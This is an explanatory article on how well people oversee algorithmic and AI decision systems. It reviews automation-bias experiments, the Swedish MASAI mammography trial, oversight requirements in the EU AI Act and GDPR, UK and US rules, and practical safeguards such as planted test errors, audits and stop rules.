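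Some of these overrides are good. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm's recommendations. Details from case reports that the algorithm hadn't used helped the researchers predict the better judges' decisions, but not the worse judges' decisions. The better judges were less likely to release people with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although that was a poor sign of future misconduct.

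Some judges had noticed the equivalent of Meehl's broken leg, a decisive fact that the system didn't take into account, while others only thought they had. The sample is too small to show how common each kind of judge is.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that prison staff in Catalonia, unlike the Wisconsin judges, agree with RisCanvi, a score that predicts reoffending, 96.8% of the time. Only 18% of the prisoners it flags as likely to reoffend do so (its positive predictive value). The staff may still be right to agree, since someone with an 18% risk may be more dangerous than most prisoners. But agreement this close leaves little room for independent judgement. The software shows its assessment first and then offers buttons to confirm or change it, so staff never have to form their own view.

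### Do explanations help?

When an AI system explained its reasons, some people became worse at spotting its bad advice, according to the largest recent test, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. Many designers hope for the opposite effect. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training whether each of 12 skin photographs showed a melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. All participants saw its prediction, and some also saw a heat map of the important areas, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from a language model.

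The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with people's answers without AI:

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. Because the AI was usually right, these explanations raised overall accuracy the most, by 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone. If people responded to a less accurate AI in the same way, written explanations would keep this advantage until the AI was wrong about 42% of the time. An organisation that chose a design by average accuracy would therefore pick the one that made people worst at catching errors.

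Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. Wrong advice barely affected their accuracy.

The figures don't quite support Zewe's claim in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's news report on the study, that clinicians were more likely to recognise the AI's mistakes. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, and wrong advice can't lower the accuracy of a doctor who would have been wrong anyway.

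The physicians also ignored a lot of good advice. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, but with its help the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only about a third. Their apparent resistance to its errors may partly be a reluctance to follow the AI at all. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence that expertise helps. The students were more likely than physicians to be right only when the AI was.

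Written explanations raised the physicians' accuracy by 17.7 points and the prediction alone raised it by 25.8, but the difference could be due to chance. The explanations did bring the physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, which could help them decide when to ask a colleague.

Other studies of explanations have equally mixed results. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students examined chest X-rays with an AI that gave different kinds of explanation, and they relied on it too much when the explanations were written. The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations made no significant difference, while the 2026 one linked them to greater augmentation. Both findings are compatible with the skin cancer results, because an explanation that makes people follow a mostly accurate system will raise their average score.

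Few researchers have checked whether explanations make medical decisions safer. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found 34 studies that measured the effect on decisions, 23 of them with positive results. Only six measured safety. Two found an improvement, two found harm, and two found mixed results or no effect.

### Boredom, workload and lost skills

Reviewers who are able to recognise a mistake may still miss it through inattention. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that if AI rarely makes errors, clinicians may become less vigilant and fail to catch the few it does make.

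The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial control rooms. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But even a motivated person can't watch closely for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens. The operator also gets less practice at the job, and then has to do it when it is hardest.

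Workload limits what even alert reviewers can catch. Someone who has to approve 200 decisions in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the reviewer can properly check only 48. Unless something flags the suspicious cases, even a perfect checker will find only about a quarter of the mistakes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify.

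Evidence of lost skill comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The share of these patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

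That is six fewer patients in every hundred, a worrying drop in such a short time. But the researchers didn't assign patients at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier clinics may have given doctors less time. The study also didn't test whether doctors had become worse at noticing growths that the AI misses. It would be surprising if they hadn't, because they have to find those growths without its help.

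### The errors that few studies count

In experiments with planted errors, people often follow the software's bad advice, but judges in American courts frequently overrule it, sometimes rightly. Experiments leave out much of what helps reviewers in practice, such as a patient who can answer questions. They also leave out the fatigue of reviewing many cases in a day.

Some of the best evidence that people can catch a machine's errors on the job comes from Allegheny County's child-abuse hotline. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied a period when a technical fault made some risk scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They knew what the caller had said, which the score didn't take into account.

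Other field studies are harder to interpret because nobody knows which advice was wrong. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which notes by doctors who used a chatbot were almost impossible to tell apart from notes by doctors who didn't. This is a good sign that the doctors weren't copying its output, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed a dangerous suggestion.

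Errors are also much more common in experiments than a buyer would tolerate in a working system. The AI gave wrong advice in half of the cases shown to the physicians in Pakistan who received flawed suggestions, in 30% of the later mammograms and in 17% of the skin photographs. If a system makes one serious mistake in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who handles 50 cases a day will see one about once a month. To observe 100 such mistakes, researchers would need about 100,000 reviewed cases, far more than these experiments included, and a way to tell which decisions were wrong.

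Average accuracy also treats every mistake as equally bad, even though missing a melanoma can be fatal. In the skin cancer experiment, AI raised the public's accuracy by 6.1 points overall, mostly because people mistook fewer harmless moles for melanomas. Accuracy on moles rose by 11.1 points. Half of the photographs showed moles and half showed melanomas, so accuracy on melanomas can have risen by only about one point.

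## What makes human oversight work, and what does the law require?

Reviewers who miss a machine's mistakes often lack the time, information or authority to catch them. Organisations can change these conditions, and recent trials have tested several ways to help reviewers. European law now requires "effective" oversight but leaves organisations to work out most of what that means.

### Four conditions for one caseworker

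Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a person can do this only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power:** the person can change what the system does, or what happens as a result.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that would reduce it.
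- **Self-control:** the person can decide what to do and follow through, which someone who is exhausted or half asleep can't.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk.

For example, a caseworker might review benefit claims that software has flagged as possible fraud. The caseworker has causal power only if they can close a flag and closing it stops the debt letter.

A system used in Polish job centres fell short of this. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted jobseekers into three groups that received different amounts of help. Advisers had the right to override it. But *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a guide from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), reports that the advisers had too much work and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides.

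The caseworker also needs to understand what a flag means. If only one flagged claim in ten involves a real problem, someone who reads "flagged" as "probably guilty" will start from the wrong place. Finding out whether a particular claim is honest then takes time. These invented figures are for one careful review:

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Read the flag and the file | 4 |
| Check the figures against payroll or bank records | 6 |
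| Phone the claimant | 8 |
| Decide and write down the reasons | 2 |
| Total | 20 |

An eight-hour day with two hours of breaks, meetings and other work leaves 360 minutes, enough for 18 careful reviews of 20 minutes each. If the software flags 60 claims a day, the caseworker has six minutes for each, which is enough to read the file and write down a decision but not to check any facts. To have every flagged claim reviewed carefully, the office could employ four caseworkers instead of one, or raise the threshold until the software flags about 18 claims a day.

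Reviewers can have even less time than this. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) gave people 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this frustrating and ineffective. They were happier with narrower approaches, such as focusing on borderline marks or on the kinds of answer the AI was bad at marking.

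An overseer's self-control depends on the job as well as the person, because few people stay alert through long, dull supervision. Effective oversight therefore includes varied work and regular breaks.

The caseworker's intentions also depend partly on the employer. An office that sets a target for debts recovered gives its staff a reason to confirm flags. Making people answer for their decisions can encourage care, but it can also discourage them from overriding the software. If they have to file a report to override it but not to confirm its output, a busy caseworker may confirm a flag that looks wrong.

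According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. People seem to sense this. In the drone-crash experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash than those who did.

The four conditions help identify what is wrong with an oversight job, but they don't specify how much power or knowledge is enough. Sterz and colleagues leave this open on purpose because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of supervision. An organisation still has to test whether its own reviewers catch mistakes.

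### Telling doctors when to be suspicious

One promising idea is to show reviewers which outputs need the most attention. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. Each assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six.

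Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw two cues:

1. A general cue gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, so that the physicians would know roughly how far to trust it.
2. A cue for each case gave the recommendation an accuracy rating and a green, amber or red light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families.

Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9 points), so the true benefit could be small or quite large. Flawed advice lowered scores by about 14 points in the earlier trial in Pakistan, so a gain of this size would be worth having, although the two trials aren't directly comparable.

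The physicians had both cues at once, so the trial can't show which one helped. The traffic light also works only if the three other models detect the mistake. They may easily detect an error researchers planted but miss one that language models tend to share. A green light on a wrong answer could then make physicians less careful than no light at all.

Another option is to hide the machine's answer until the reviewer has made a preliminary decision. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites experiments in which this improved the decisions people made with algorithms. Sterz and colleagues add that people like such systems less. Reviews also take longer, because the reviewer has to do the whole job before seeing the answer.

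Systems can also narrow the choice instead of making a single recommendation. In conformal prediction, software produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 95%. The software decides if the set has only one answer, and a person picks from the set if it has several. Sterz and colleagues report that on some tasks this made decisions more accurate than letting people choose from all the options.

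### Dividing the work in breast screening

In most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed in 2024, a person saw the AI's advice and then made the final decision. A large Swedish trial called MASAI instead used AI to decide which mammograms needed two radiologists to read them. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram in Sweden's screening programme.

AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* describes a study in which an AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

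If one scan in ten scores 10, then 1,000 scans need 1,100 readings instead of 2,000, which is 45% fewer. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports an actual reduction of 44% and 29% more cancers detected.

Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have harmed the patient. The researchers' main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. These include the cancers that screening missed. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the final results for 105,934 women, whom the trial assigned at random:

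| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AusDoc's headline is too confident in presenting this as a proven reduction. The researchers set out to show that AI wouldn't increase the rate by more than 20%, and they did. The gain in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.031).

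This randomised trial provides some of the best evidence for any arrangement of people and AI, because it took place in ordinary practice and measured cancers that turned up later, not just agreement with a radiologist. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial doesn't show that AI could safely clear women by itself. It also can't separate the benefit of using AI to choose how many radiologists read each scan from the benefit of using it to help them detect cancers.

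### Different mistakes

A second opinion is most useful when it comes from someone who makes different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and the majority decides. The group is right about 90% of the time if the judges' mistakes are unrelated, but only 80% of the time if they always make the same mistakes.

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of this effect. Researchers compared doctors' diagnoses of more than 2,100 written medical cases with those of five AI models, and simulated groups by combining the answers. Groups of AI models beat 85% of the individual doctors on average, but mixed groups of doctors and models were the most accurate. A doctor often knew the answer when the AI models failed.

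The study was a simulation in which the doctors and the models never worked together, which may be why the results are so good. A doctor who has already read the AI's answer may repeat its mistake, and the group then loses the independent opinion that made it accurate. The simulation supports collecting the two opinions separately, but it can't show what would happen in a clinic, where someone also has to treat the patient.

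### What the EU's AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act imposes special duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, lending and policing. Article 14 covers human oversight. It applies mainly to providers, the companies that develop a system, and requires them to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the text as amended in July 2026, lists what the people in charge must be able to do:

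- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for police, border and asylum authorities.

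The European Commission's *Article 26* also sets duties for deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. They must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them. If they have reason to think the system poses a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the regulator.

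Melanie Fink, a professor of European law at Leiden, tries to define "effective" more precisely in a 2026 commentary on the Act. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarises her reading, which looks at the overseer's authority, comprehension of the system and working environment. These largely match the four conditions. Authority is causal power, comprehension is epistemic access, and a good environment makes it easier to stay alert and want to do the job well.

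Fink also thinks organisations should give people tasks they can do well. She argues that people are poor at checking whether an algorithm's output is accurate, but can give those affected the hearing they are entitled to. MASAI and the physician trial suggest she is a little too pessimistic about checking, at least when the system directs people's attention well.

Neither article sets a minimum time per case, so the caseworker with six minutes per claim might have every power on the list and still check almost nothing. Much depends on how regulators test compliance. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) compares using a checklist with measuring whether staff catch errors. An auditor with a checklist can quickly confirm that the screen has an override button and that staff have been trained. Measuring whether staff catch errors is harder,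 but it is much closer to what the Act is meant to achieve.

The rule on automation bias is especially hard to enforce. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the causes of the bias don't match the way the Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider can put a warning on the screen, for example, but the deployer decides how many cases each person reviews. It is also hard to prove that a reviewer was biased when nobody knows what the right decision would have been.

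These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. According to the National Law Review, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

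### When a score counts as a decision

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

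In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for organisations to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click "approve" on each one. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-rating agency, which had given a lender a poor score for a woman who was then refused a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave her only general information. It argued that it only supplied scores and that the lender made the decisions.

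The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in people's legal protection, because the lender usually can't explain how the agency calculated the score, and the agency could say that it had decided nothing.

Under the ruling, Article 22 may not apply if a lender treats the score as one fact among several and often departs from it. But an organisation can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee involved if a low score nearly always leads to a refusal. In February 2025 the same court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system used their data, and that handing over a complex formula isn't enough.

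*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that the two EU laws seem to require different kinds of oversight. Article 22 is most naturally read as requiring a human in the loop for each decision, while Article 14 requires someone who can monitor the system and step in. The second arrangement can protect people better, because a supervisor who examines results across thousands of claims and can halt the system may prevent more harm than an employee who approves each claim without reading it.

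### Britain and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its limits on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can leave most decisions that significantly affect people to software, as long as they tell those people and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain where a decision uses sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", even if a person formally approves it.

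The United States has no general federal law like Article 22. An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, monitor it, train its operators and offer those affected a way to appeal. Agencies must stop using systems that don't comply, unless they obtain a waiver. The memo doesn't bind private companies or state governments.

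Some states have their own rules. From January 2027, California will require businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as hiring or lending, to notify people and in many cases let them opt out. The rules don't cover a decision if a person knows how to interpret the output, considers it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. This test is clearer than "meaningful", but it still doesn't address the reviewer's workload.

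### Can a reviewer make a bad system look safe?

Green argues that many of these rules wrongly assume that people can correct an algorithm's mistakes. Most of the evidence suggests that they can't do so reliably. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and official documents on government algorithms from around the world and found three approaches, all of which he says rest on this assumption. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed that staff must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

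If that is right, requiring a reviewer may make things worse. People who would otherwise object to a faulty system may accept it because a person makes the final decision, and the organisation can blame that person when something goes wrong. In one of Green's examples, Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed the detectives' sloppy work, although he himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

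Green also criticises a 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court, which let judges consider the COMPAS reoffending score when sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use one that never does. The court should have asked whether COMPAS was good enough to change sentences.

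He doesn't want governments to remove the reviewers and let the software decide. Instead, an agency would have to justify both the algorithm and the oversight before using them:

1. The agency explains in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all. Some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, would be banned outright. For the rest, the case is weaker the more discretion the decision needs and the less reliable the algorithm is.
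2. It shows by experiment that people can oversee the algorithm and make better decisions with it. Developers would start with members of the public, then test the staff who will do the job.
3. It publishes the evidence, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the system. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.
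4. If the system goes ahead, the agency keeps monitoring how staff use it.

The strongest part of this proposal is its demand for evidence about how people and software work together. A vendor's accuracy figures can't show what a caseworker will do with 60 flags a day. MASAI shows that people and software can be tested together even on a large scale.

Public approval is a weaker safeguard, because voters and politicians can want a harsh system. Dutch politicians demanded the crackdown on childcare benefits, and Australian ministers backed Robodebt. Green may also be too pessimistic about reviewers. The judges in the Wisconsin bail trial, which came after his survey, made better decisions than the score alone would have. He acknowledges that staff at the Allegheny County child-abuse hotline overrode many of the software's errors.

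### The person whose case is unusual

Defenders of individual review can reply that its purpose is also to protect people with unusual circumstances, not just to improve average accuracy. Suppose an office handles 10,000 benefit claims, and the software gets 50 wrong because they involve circumstances it wasn't designed for. Reviewers correct 30 of these but also change 40 correct decisions to wrong ones, so review adds ten errors overall. An agency that looked only at the total would abolish review, and the 30 people would lose the only protection they had.

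Whether review is worth keeping then depends on the consequences of the errors. If the 40 new mistakes cause week-long delays and the 30 corrections prevent evictions, the office should clearly keep review. It might also do better by sending reviewers only the claims that look unusual and those where the claimant asks to speak to someone. Green accepts that decisions involving ethics and context need human judgement, so this reply counts less against him than against anyone who would automate the whole process.

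If 50 in 10,000 claims are unusual, an experiment with 400 claims drawn from the ordinary caseload would include about two unusual ones, far too few to show whether reviewers help with them. To find out, an agency has to collect unusual cases deliberately and add them to the test.

Many laws offer human review only after the decision. Green criticises this because people who have already been harmed then have to seek help themselves.

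### Safeguards beyond the reviewer

#### A pilot that can fail

Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot was useful because the city stopped the project when the results were bad. Other organisations can make stopping a failing project more likely by agreeing on a stopping rule before they start, when there are no disappointing results to explain away.

Suppose half of an office's fraud investigations find a real problem, and the office wants new software to do at least as well. It could set a rule to stop the pilot if fewer than 40 of the first 100 investigations find a problem. The chance of stopping the pilot by mistake is about 2% if the software is as good as the current method, and the chance of stopping it is about 83% if the software's true success rate is 35%. The office would need separate rules for other harms, such as wrongly flagging one group more often, and larger samples to detect them.

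#### Planted errors

Serious mistakes can be so rare that a manager would wait years to find out whether reviewers notice them. The EDPS describes how airports address this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times. Screeners learn at once whether they caught or missed each one. The system keeps them alert and measures their performance.

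A benefits office could do the same with fictional claims. If ten caseworkers each receive one planted error a day, the office has 200 results after 20 working days. If they catch 120, the catch rate is 60%, give or take about seven points. The fictional claims must never lead to real letters or payments, and the planted errors have to resemble the system's real mistakes. Even then, the office would learn little about kinds of error that nobody has thought to plant.

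A low catch rate may justify adding a second reviewer. If each catches 60% of errors independently, together they catch 84%. But the second reviewer has to decide without seeing the first one's answer, because otherwise they may just agree with it.

#### Outside audits

An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation 95% of the time. As with the prison score in Catalonia, this agreement doesn't show whether the recommendations were right. To find out, auditors need to independently investigate a random sample of cases, including some the system rated as low risk.

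The EDPS warns that sampling happens after the decisions have taken effect and doesn't directly help people outside the sample. Its guide also recommends replacing auditors from time to time so they don't grow too close to the organisation they check.

#### Appeals that change the system

A successful appeal may correct only one decision, as happened repeatedly with Robodebt. An office that records why appeals succeed can spot a wider fault early. If 20 people with irregular earnings win for the same reason, the office should look for everyone else in that position and correct their cases without waiting for them to complain.

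#### Someone who can switch it off

None of these checks helps much if the people who receive the results can't act on them. In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set grades after the pandemic closed schools. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm.

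A caseworker needs the power to override a single decision, but the power to stop the whole system should belong to a named manager who sees the planted-error results, the audits and the appeals, and whose career doesn't depend on the project's success. That manager also needs a way to keep the service running once the system is off. If an office has no one left who can process claims by hand, switching off the software may mean that nobody gets paid.
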